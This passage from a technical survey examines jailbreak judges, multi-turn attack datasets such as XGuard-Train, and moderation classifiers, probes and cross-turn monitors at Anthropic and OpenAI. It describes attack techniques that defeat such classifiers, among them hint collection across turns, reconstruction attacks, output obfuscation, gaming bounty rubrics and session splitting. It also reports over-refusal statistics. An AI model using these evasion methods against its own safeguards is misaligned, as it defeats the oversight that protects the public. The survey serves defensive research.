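Most of these labels come from automated judges, which don't all define success the same way. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six common judges and notes that one may count a reply as a successful jailbreak while another rejects it. *JailMeter* (2026) counts only complete answers as successes. In its tests, HarmBench's judging method found 81% of the successful attacks, but only 53% of the replies it flagged met that definition.

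*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three chat models used as judges were right in 81% to 94% of their flags but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. If these rates held in a test with 300 replies, 100 of them harmful, the classifier would flag about 117, giving an attack success rate of 39%, while the least sensitive chat model would flag six or seven, giving a rate of about 2%.

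Training on a harmless conversation mislabeled as an attack encourages over-refusal. Missing a harmful reply can be worse. Miah and colleagues replace the recorded reply with a refusal only where the Claude model declines, so any harmful reply it misses goes into training as a correct answer.

Judges also need enough context. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a test of multi-turn attacks, each judge receives the attacker's goal and the current reply but no earlier replies. At turn 4 of the crossword conversation, such a judge would learn that something has keys and would have little reason to object.

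Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the user's messages from 91 successful attacks in their dataset and asked it whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. They left out attacks in which the user's intent was a matter of opinion, such as those on the hidden word. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attacks, and 78.0% when its instructions included the team's taxonomy of techniques. It missed 18 attacks both times. The test contained no harmless dialogues, so the taxonomy may just have made GPT-5 more suspicious, and we can't tell how many false positives it would cause. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 identified on average only about a quarter of the technique families that the human annotators had marked.

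A judge that works well on old attacks may not work on new ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges became less reliable when the attack or the target model changed. A developer should therefore have people label a sample of each new batch and measure the judge's errors on it.

### Why random test conversations are not enough

If a developer turns the crossword conversation into six examples and divides them at random, some will probably go into the training set and others into the test set. The classifier can then score well by recognising a conversation it has already seen. Keeping all of a conversation's examples in the same set prevents this, but Reader 17 may have asked about 10 across in the same way in another conversation, which could go into the other set. A stricter test keeps all of a person's attacks, all attacks on one target or a whole attack family out of the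 training data. Miah and colleagues reserved 120 of their 300 harmful requests for testing and included two automated attacks that they had not used in training.

A model trained on conversations from one attack can remain vulnerable to others, so testing it only with that attack can make it look safer than it is. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on SafeMTData, a dataset generated with an automated attack called ActorAttack. ActorAttack then succeeded on only 8.9% of targets, but their own attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded on 49.1%.

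Some harmless examples also need to be held out of training. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents, holds out one of seven attack families at a time, along with harmless sessions from the same computers. Otherwise, a detector could learn to recognise the computers rather than the attacks.

Even a family of attacks left out of training can be easy to detect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. The detector was trained on three families of attacks and tested on a fourth, and the experiment was repeated so that each family was left out once. On average, it caught 99.98% of the attacks from the omitted family, with no false positives. The detector may be excellent, but the four families may also resemble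 each other more than they resemble ordinary prompts. The harmless prompts for training and testing also seem to come from one collection, which would make the task easier still.

### What training on XGuard-Train achieved

Rahman and colleagues also built XGuard-Train, a much larger dataset than SafeMTData. They took 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories from an existing collection and ran X-Teaming on them. In X-Teaming, one component plans several approaches to each request, another conducts the conversation, and a third scores every reply. This produced about 30,000 conversations with an average of 5.1 turns. Rahman and colleagues replaced the harmful replies in successful attacks with refusals.

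They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 14,000 of these conversations together with ordinary instruction data. The table gives ASR per target request.

| Training data | X-Teaming, figures in the text | X-Teaming, larger attack budget | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 80.5% | not given | 44.0% |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1% | 93.7% | 8.9% |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 52.2% | 18.9% |

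The paper reports two sets of X-Teaming results. According to a footnote, the higher figures, in the results table, come from a larger attack budget, with up to 50 plans per target and ten turns. The lower figures, in the text, presumably come from the usual, smaller budget. If so, the improvement is real, but a more persistent attacker still succeeds on about half the targets.

X-Teaming generated both the training data and the attacks in the first two columns, so the fall from 44.0% to 18.9% against ActorAttack is better evidence that the training carries over to other attacks. The model did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics. When a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was trained, X-Teaming's success rate against it fell from 79.2% to 40.9%. Its general knowledge scores stayed about the same, but its accuracy on school-level maths problems dropped from 70% to 63%. Neither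 model became much safer against single adversarial prompts.

Miah and colleagues later tested a model trained on XGuard-Train against seven multi-turn attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded on 44.4% of targets, compared with 74.9% for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ActorAttack succeeded on 19.2%, close to the original result, but three attacks still succeeded on more than half the targets, including X-Teaming at 58.3%. The share of harmless but sensitive prompts that the model answered in full fell from 93.0% to 87.5%. This test was broader than the original, but Miah and colleagues ran it themselves while promoting a rival defence, so they had little incentive to get the best out of XGuard-Train.

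In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found a larger increase in over-refusal. To make Zephyr-7B, a small open model, safer, they used 3,808 single questions that it had answered badly rather than the human dialogues. They paired each bad answer with a safer one from GPT-3.5 and added the pairs to about 62,000 existing ones for preference training. After this training, their attacker was less able to turn safe replies into unsafe ones over five rounds, but the model's refusal rate on 250 safe prompts rose from 2.8% to 16.0%. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because GPT-4 refused 13.2%. The added questions came from red-teaming, apparently without matching harmless questions, which may explain part of the increase.

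### Whether to publish attack data

Rahman and colleagues published XGuard-Train along with the trained models and the attack system. They argue that defenders lack multi-turn data and that determined attackers would find the same weaknesses anyway. Publication also lets others check the results. Yan and colleagues, for example, used XGuard-Train as their main test of detection. A small developer without a red team may have no other source of attacks on this scale.

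The main argument against publication is that attackers can use the data too. Replacing the harmful replies with refusals removes the dangerous answers but leaves the attacker's messages, which others can reuse. Zhang and colleagues built their attacker for defensive research, but it shows that such reuse is plausible.

An automated attack system is probably riskier to publish than its transcripts. Transcripts become less useful as models change, but the system can adapt to new models. Defenders want the system for the same reason, so there is no easy way to help them without also helping attackers.

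Researchers have tried several compromises. Rahman and colleagues ask users to agree to use the data only for research and defence, which won't stop anyone willing to lie. Miah and colleagues describe a gated release under a research-only licence. The Scale AI team left out the model's replies, which makes its data safer but less useful, because anyone training an exchange classifier would have to generate new replies.

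Publishing test examples can also spoil the test, since developers may train on them, deliberately or not, so some attack families should stay private even after the rest are published. For the training data, a sensible default would be to release benign twins and old attacks that no longer work, and to share new attacks only with developers who can fix the weakness. Whether a full release helps defenders more than attackers is a matter of judgement. Rahman and colleagues believe it does, but they don't measure either effect.

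## Moderation classifiers in deployed systems

Once an attacker has bypassed a model's trained refusals, something outside the model has to stop the reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both run moderation classifiers alongside their most capable models for this purpose. Anthropic has published most of the design of its classifiers, along with the results of tests in which it paid people to try to break them.

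### Why a second model helps

By turn 4 of the crossword conversation about the piano, the assistant has given three hints, and a fourth looks like the natural continuation. A classifier reads the same text only to score whether it breaks a rule, not to continue it. It never replies, so the attacker can't bargain with it. The attacker's messages now have to get the reply from the assistant and keep that reply from looking like a violation.

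*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested input and output classifiers on a random tenth of the prompts that red-teamers had sent to Anthropic's first such system. With ordinary safety training alone, the assistant gave a harmful answer to about 14% of these prompts. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because the red-teamers had reworded many requests so heavily that they no longer asked for anything harmful. The classifiers therefore prevented nearly all the harmful answers, but few of the prompts would have produced one even without them.

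A moderation classifier is usually a language model as well, so carefully chosen text can mislead it too. It adds the most protection when its mistakes differ from the assistant's. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals of requests related to biological misuse separately from the classifiers for this reason.

Sharma and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the assistant itself on successful attacks, but in these early experiments the improvement didn't carry over reliably, for example from prose to code.

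### What each kind of classifier reads

An input classifier scores input to the assistant before the assistant replies. It can therefore block a request before any of the reply is written, but it has to predict what the reply will be. At turn 4, for example, the reader asks whether the instrument has keys, which does no damage if the assistant declines to answer.

An output classifier scores only the model's reply, so it can catch plainly prohibited content however cleverly the attacker asked for it. But it would let through a reply such as "yes, it has keys", because its input doesn't include the questions that make the reply harmful.

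An exchange classifier also reads the questions, so it can detect that this hint leaves only one possible answer. But a model large enough to interpret the whole exchange has to run for as long as the assistant is writing.

Output and exchange classifiers also have to work quickly because most chat products stream the reply, showing it to the user as the model generates it. Waiting for a classifier to read the full reply before showing it would make the product feel slow. A streaming classifier instead updates its score every token or every few tokens. The system cuts the reply off when the score crosses a threshold, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared.

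### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers system of January 2025 combined an input classifier with a streaming output classifier. It is named after its "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block topics such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allow topics such as high-school chemistry. Like benign twins, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the allowed topics help keep the classifiers from blocking legitimate requests.

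Sharma and colleagues generated the training data from these rules. A model trained only to be helpful wrote questions for every category and then both harmful and harmless replies. A second model removed accidental refusals. The team then made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaking techniques. An automated red-teamer added new attacks, including multi-turn ones, and outside contractors supplied ordinary harmless text.

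Unlike with recorded attacks, the developer writes the rule before the examples exist, and the rule largely determines their labels. When a new threat appears, the developer can add a category to the constitution and generate new data without waiting for examples from real attackers. The drawback is that the classifier learns from generated attacks, which are limited to those a language model could think of.

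The output classifier has to predict from the first few words whether the complete reply will turn out harmful. At each token *t* it produces a score $z_t$, called a logit, which the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts to a probability. Once the system has stopped a reply, it can't take the decision back, so what counts in use is the highest probability so far. Training on that maximum alone is unstable, because only one token in each reply then produces a learning signal. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

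$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s).$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, when every token counts separately, and rises to 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all target requests in a domain. The targets were ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a single report could earn up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of facts drawn from an unprotected model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average. The red-teamers knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

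Sharma and colleagues estimate that the red-teamers spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, although nine contained answers to more than six. When full detail was required, no report had more than five. The best attacks mainly exploited the grading. Some red-teamers softened a question until it was nearly harmless, while others elicited very long replies that earned rubric points through their length. One report seemed to show an attack that worked on every question, but this was due to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

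The system that resisted these attackers also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which makes it unusable as a product. The figures usually quoted, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computing, come from a later version that used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. This version blocked over 95% of attempts on an automated test with attack techniques held out of training, compared with 14% for the assistant alone, but no red-teamers had attacked it. Sharma and colleagues therefore showed strong resistance to human attackers in one system and acceptable increases in refusals and computing in another. The 0.38-point increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The improved method would have refused about 1.7% of traffic if applied to the constitution used in the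 bounty.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary for general readers, mentions a bug bounty in which someone found one universal jailbreak. This doesn't match the results above, so the bounty was probably part of a later programme.

### Two weaknesses and the exchange classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this design. In reconstruction attacks, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a longer harmless text for the model to reassemble, so the input classifier finds no request to block. In output obfuscation, the model answers in disguised terms, and some replies are impossible to understand without reading the question.

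Both attacks exploit the use of two separate classifiers that each read only half of the exchange. They also make the model less capable, since it has to solve a puzzle as well as answer the question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. This loss makes the attacks somewhat less useful to an attacker, though the difference between the two scores suggests that a better-designed attack might reduce capability less.

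Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the assistant writes it. Cunningham and colleagues found that it needed no special training, because their existing input classifier already worked well when they gave it the reply too. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, whose output classifier was a smaller model.

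The measure of robustness was the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to at least six of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the rubric score of an unprotected model's answer. Red-teamers found 13 in the older design over 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the finders' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

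### The cascade

Most users never come near a forbidden topic, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every exchange wastes most of that compute. A cascade screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag only triggers a second check that the user never notices.

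In Anthropic's two-stage version, the first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If one run of the second stage costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.433,$$

and the first stage's share of it is

$$\frac{1/3}{0.433} \approx 77\%.$$

This matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore save little, and the screening is the obvious place to look for further savings.

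By this arithmetic, the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than running the second stage on everything. The reported reduction relative to the single exchange classifier is larger, a factor of 5.4, but the team had also switched to a newer second-stage model that by itself used three times less compute. The cascade and the remaining changes therefore account for a factor of about 1.8.

A cascade also has a weakness that doesn't appear in its costs. An attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second, however good the second is. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches

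$$0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 93\%.$$

Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections.

### Reading the assistant's own activations

The next step was to replace the first stage with something almost free. A linear probe takes the assistant's activations at each token, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

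$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b.$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token *t* from all the model's layers, while the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ come from training. The probe adds little computation because the assistant has already produced these activations while processing the text. Using Google's open Gemma models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many.

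Training the probe is difficult because each exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe must give a score at every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with the same innocent paragraph. If training pushes the score at every token towards the exchange's label, the probe learns to rate that shared paragraph as equally likely to be harmful or harmless, which would be useless for deciding when to stop a reply.

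Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. First, they averaged the logits over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Averaging the scores of the last 16 tokens helps keep one odd token from raising an alarm. If one token scores 14 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1, which still counts as harmless because it is below zero. The deployed classifier instead uses an exponential moving average, which updates a single stored number and doesn't need the last 16 scores.

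The other change gives most weight in training to the places where the probe is most confident of harm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label *y* a lower probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

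Suppose an exchange has three scored positions, with averaged logits of −4, −3 and 3. The last position receives 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.06, whereas an unweighted average would be about 2.4 because it would count the low scores at the first two positions as errors. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 3.0 and the unweighted one about 1.0. The weighted loss therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for low scores early in a harmful exchange, but heavily for a confident false alarm. This suits streaming systems, where one alarm cuts off everything that follows, and escalating conversations, where the early text is itself harmless.

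Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with external classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not used in training. They set each classifier's threshold to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The probe let fewer attacks through than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger second-stage one. The attack success rate per exchange was about 1.4% when the probe had access to all layers and higher when it had access to fewer.

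Averaging the probe's logit with the larger classifier's gave the best results. Their rankings of the attacks were less similar than those of two external classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the larger classifier detect different signs of an attack. The advantage may be slightly overstated, because the team chose the weights for each pair on the same data it used for testing. The evaluation was also static, so none of the attackers was trying to fool a probe.

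Anthropic also argues for probes on the grounds that an attacker can manipulate what Claude writes much more easily than what it represents internally. Microsoft's study of Crescendo attacks gives some reason to doubt this, because a probe rated the same harmful reply as less harmful when it followed a friendly conversation. A probe reads the activations of the model under attack, so it is less independent than a separate classifier. The problem may not carry over to Anthropic's probes, since Microsoft trained its probes on single exchanges from a small model, while Anthropic's training data includes many kinds of attack. Testing Anthropic's probes on successful multi-turn attacks of increasing length would settle the question.

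In the final system, the probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The decision to block a reply depends on both the probe score and the classifier score. If the cut-off were zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −2 would give a combined score of 0.2, and the system would block the reply. With a classifier score of −3, the combined score would be −0.25, and the system would allow the reply.

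Since the probe uses almost no compute, the whole system uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The two-stage cascade used 43.3% by the same measure. This roughly eightfold difference agrees with the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

### Comparing the four systems

The table brings together the red-teaming results and costs. The intervals in the third column are calculations from the published counts.

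| System and the model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Production traffic blocked | Compute relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% | 150% |
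| Two-stage cascade, Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

In the last column, the final system's 3.5% is a share of the computing used by the old pair of classifiers, not by the assistant. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4 traffic. That is about what one would expect, since if the old classifiers added 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is 0.8%.

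Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the blocking rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample. The old design in the table blocked 0.073%, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. The final system blocks somewhat more than the two-stage cascade did. A version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* listed for ICLR 2026 presents that cascade as the production-grade system, so its headline rate is 0.036%.

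The savings in computing are large and well documented. The gain in robustness is less certain, because it depends on very few events. If red-teamers come across vulnerabilities at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per thousand queries, then the number they find in *n* thousand queries follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda n)^k e^{-\lambda n}}{k!}.$$

A 95% interval contains the rates under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the upper limit is 0.028 per thousand queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 5.6 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none only 2.5% of the time. For 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, the lower limit is 0.010 per thousand. The intervals overlap from 0.010 to 0.028, so the old and new systems could share any rate in that range.

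Two systems can differ even if their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. The final system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries. If both were equally vulnerable, the chance that it would account for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities is about 15%. The evidence for exchange classification in general is stronger. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old design, the same method gives about a 4% chance of a split at least this favourable. Pooling the results after seeing them makes this evidence look a little stronger than it is.

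The campaigns differed in other ways besides the defence. The protected models were different, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, let participants study the old ones, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for partial ones. Some of these changes helped the attackers, but the lower payment may have discouraged people from reporting partial attacks. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

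Anthropic states that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions. Red-teamers found one vulnerability, which yielded answers to at least six. This attack would count as universal under the definition in a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues, which requires success on only a majority of the target questions. A defender may reasonably care about the difference between six answers and eight if a weapon requires every step, but a reader who knows only Anthropic's statement would probably assume that red-teamers had found nothing similar.

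Nobody in the bounty answered all eight questions against the two-stage cascade either. But according to another footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the strongest reason not to treat the zero for the final system as proof of safety. That system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, but the cascade's record shows that results can depend heavily on who is attacking and with what tools.

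These tests cover only attempts to get detailed answers about weapons. The red-teamers could use any number of turns, and in 2025 their techniques included gradual escalation and splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. But neither team separates its red-teaming results by number of turns, so the table can't show whether the classifiers stop multi-turn attacks as reliably as single prompts. The results also don't carry over to other subjects, such as malware or fraud, for which Anthropic would need a different constitution.

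### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is 500 flags per million queries. Whether the flags are mostly right depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of queries are attacks and the system catches a share *r* of them, the proportion of flags that are correct is

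$$\frac{\pi r}{0.0005} \le \frac{\pi}{0.0005}.$$

If a system flags 500 of every million queries and one query in 100,000 is an attack, at most ten of those flags, or 2%, can be correct. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, the limit is 20%. For half the flags to be correct, at least one query in 4,000 would have to be an attack. Anthropic doesn't publish the real proportion of attacks, which is probably very small for weapons questions.

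A single flag is therefore poor evidence that a user meant harm. It may still justify stopping a reply, because a false alarm denies a harmless user an answer, while a missed attack could contribute to a weapon. Banning an account over one flag would be much harder to justify.

Longer conversations also give the system more chances to interrupt. If each query in a harmless conversation had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in 20 queries would be

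$$1 - 0.9995^{20} \approx 1\%.$$

In practice the flags aren't independent, and a few people who work near the forbidden subjects would receive many while most people would never receive one. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the 2026 probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Even with an average of 0.05%, chemists could be flagged often enough for it to be a serious nuisance.

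Developers can also accept more false positives when a model is more dangerous. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, soon after the launch of Claude Fable 5, asking the model "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model. The question later received a normal answer. This one example doesn't establish the overall false-positive rate, but it shows that even a harmless question far removed from weapons can trigger a strict filter.

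### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI screens GPT-6 Astra conversations with two tiers of classifiers. A fast first tier checks every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content. Text flagged by any classifier in this tier goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to decide which category of OpenAI's threat taxonomy a reply falls into. The system blocks replies in the high-risk categories.

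Anthropic's first-tier probe checks for signs of harm, while OpenAI's first-tier topical classifiers check for a particular subject. A biology student and an attacker would both trigger a topic filter, so it is harder for an attacker to get past it just by sounding innocent. However, OpenAI's second tier probably has to process a lot of ordinary science as a result. Disguising the subject, as in output obfuscation, could defeat either kind of filter.

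OpenAI also runs classifiers on its models' activations, a method it first deployed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Some of these classifiers help detect topics. In higher-risk uses, others detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. When one of these flags a reply, the system pauses streaming while a separate check examines the text, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. A false alarm at this point briefly delays the reply instead of blocking it. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one.

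The two companies disclose different things. Cunningham and colleagues give formulas, vulnerability counts and relative compute use, although the 2025 paper omitted some details for security. OpenAI explains what happens after content is flagged and which kinds of assistance it restricts, but keeps information that might help attackers in an internal report. It also describes programmes that loosen restrictions for vetted biologists and security researchers, which is one way to reduce false positives for the people most likely to encounter them.

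OpenAI's card includes one outside measurement of both kinds of error, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. The 4.7% of benign requests that failed can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, because Anthropic's figure covers all traffic and counts only classifier blocks, while SecureBio tested biology requests and also counted the model's own refusals.

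Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the safeguarded model. They were told which layer had blocked them, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and the company added mitigations for them. It expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them hard to find.

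OpenAI has widened the context that its cyber-abuse monitors read for accounts it considers high-risk. Its cybersecurity threat model also includes session splitting, even across several accounts, which a classifier that scores one exchange at a time can't detect.

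## Monitors that track risk across turns and sessions

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every turn can detect when several acceptable hints add up to an answer, but the compute it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A monitor that scores each turn once and keeps a running total needs less compute, but a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject can slowly accumulate a high enough score to be blocked.

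### Rules for adding up risk

Suppose a classifier scores each question in a crossword conversation from 0 to 1. In this invented version, the reader asks outright for the answer at turn 2, gets a refusal, and then starts collecting hints. A per-turn threshold flags any turn that scores above 0.6. A running maximum uses the same limit but remembers the highest score so far. A decaying sum carries over part of the earlier total:

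$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + s_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of turn *t*, and $\lambda$ sets how much earlier scores count toward the total. In the table, $\lambda$ is 0.8, and the monitor flags any total above 1.

| Turn | The reader asks | Score | Per-turn threshold | Running maximum | Decaying sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | what kind of thing it is | 0.1 | allow | allow | 0.10, allow |
| 2 | for the answer | 0.7 | flag | flag | 0.78, allow |
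| 3 | about a different clue | 0.1 | allow | flag | 0.72, allow |
| 4 | whether it has strings | 0.3 | allow | flag | 0.88, allow |
| 5 | whether it has keys | 0.4 | allow | flag | 1.10, flag |
| 6 | for the first letter | 0.5 | allow | flag | 1.38, flag |

The per-turn threshold stops only the blunt request, which the assistant refused anyway. The running maximum stops everything from turn 2 on, including the innocent question about another clue. The decaying sum allows the blunt request and triggers when the hints accumulate.

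The decaying sum does best here, but it fails on other conversations. If every turn scores *s*, the total approaches $s/(1-\lambda)$. For a chemistry student whose questions all score 0.25, the total approaches 1.25, and the student is flagged at turn 8 even though no question was worse than the first. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 prevents this, because the student's total then never exceeds 0.5. But the reader collecting hints also goes unflagged, with a total that ends at 0.83. No value of $\lambda$ works for every conversation, because the rule uses only the scores, and a persistent student and a patient attacker can produce similar ones.

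Averaging is worse, since an attacker can lower the average by adding harmless turns. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that finds averaging inherently insufficient. It instead runs three separate checks before the assistant answers and blocks if any one of them fires. This prevents a strong signal from being averaged away, but the false positives add up. Three independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless messages would together flag about 3%. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) uses a scoring formula that a proxy server can compute without calling a language model, so it would need far less compute than most of the monitors below.

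All these rules need some signal in the individual turns. If each hint in the piano conversation scored 0.05, the decaying sum could never exceed 0.25, however many hints the reader collected. To catch that reader, a monitor has to evaluate the turns together.

### Reading the whole conversation at lower cost

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) shortens a conversation before passing it to a guard model, which is a language model trained as a moderation classifier. The method discards the assistant's replies and puts the user's messages in a list. On SafeDialBench, a public collection of multi-turn attacks, this cut the average input for one model from 3,231 tokens to 173. Kim fine-tuned three open guard models on lists in three formats and compared them with versions trained on full conversations. The table gives the share of attacks each one detected.

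| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphenated list | Numbered list | List written as Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim's main result is 93.8%, but the same model drops to 33.6% when numbers replace the hyphens and the messages stay the same. A monitor this sensitive to punctuation would be hard to rely on. The other two models always did better with the full conversation.

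There are also reasons to doubt the 93.8% itself. The full-conversation version of Qwen3Guard scored exactly 54.9% in all three training runs, although runs with different random seeds normally differ a little. The hyphenated version also used different seeds from every other configuration. More importantly, Kim gives no false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, where a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Kim reports false positives only for LlamaGuard on a smaller test, in which it flagged one or two of 93 harmless conversations, depending on the format.

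The paper also reports that training used 93 times fewer tokens, but compression explains only part of this. The full-conversation versions train on every stage of a dialogue (turn 1, then turns 1 and 2, and so on), and Kim's count for them includes the tokens used to generate the assistant's replies. The compressed versions train once on each finished dialogue. For ten turns, with 100 tokens in each message and each reply, Kim's formulas give 21,000 tokens for the full-conversation version and 1,000 for the compressed one. Training the compressed version on every stage would take 5,500 tokens, and it may well need this training to catch attacks before they finish.

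Dropping the replies has another drawback, which Kim acknowledges. In the piano conversation, the guard model's input would show that someone asked whether the instrument has keys, but not whether the assistant answered. Kim didn't test attackers who know how the compression works.

The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* keeps the replies. A small language model reads each message separately and produces a summary of it as a list of numbers. A second network then reads the summaries in order and can look back at individual words. Most of the saving is in attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens of a text with each other. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, the number of comparisons per layer is

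$$(24 \times 256)^2 \approx 37.7 \text{ million}$$

when the model reads them as one text, but only

$$24 \times 256^2 \approx 1.6 \text{ million}$$

when it reads them one by one. The second network adds comparatively little. Because the summary of one message doesn't depend on the others, a service could presumably store the summaries and process only the newest message at each turn.

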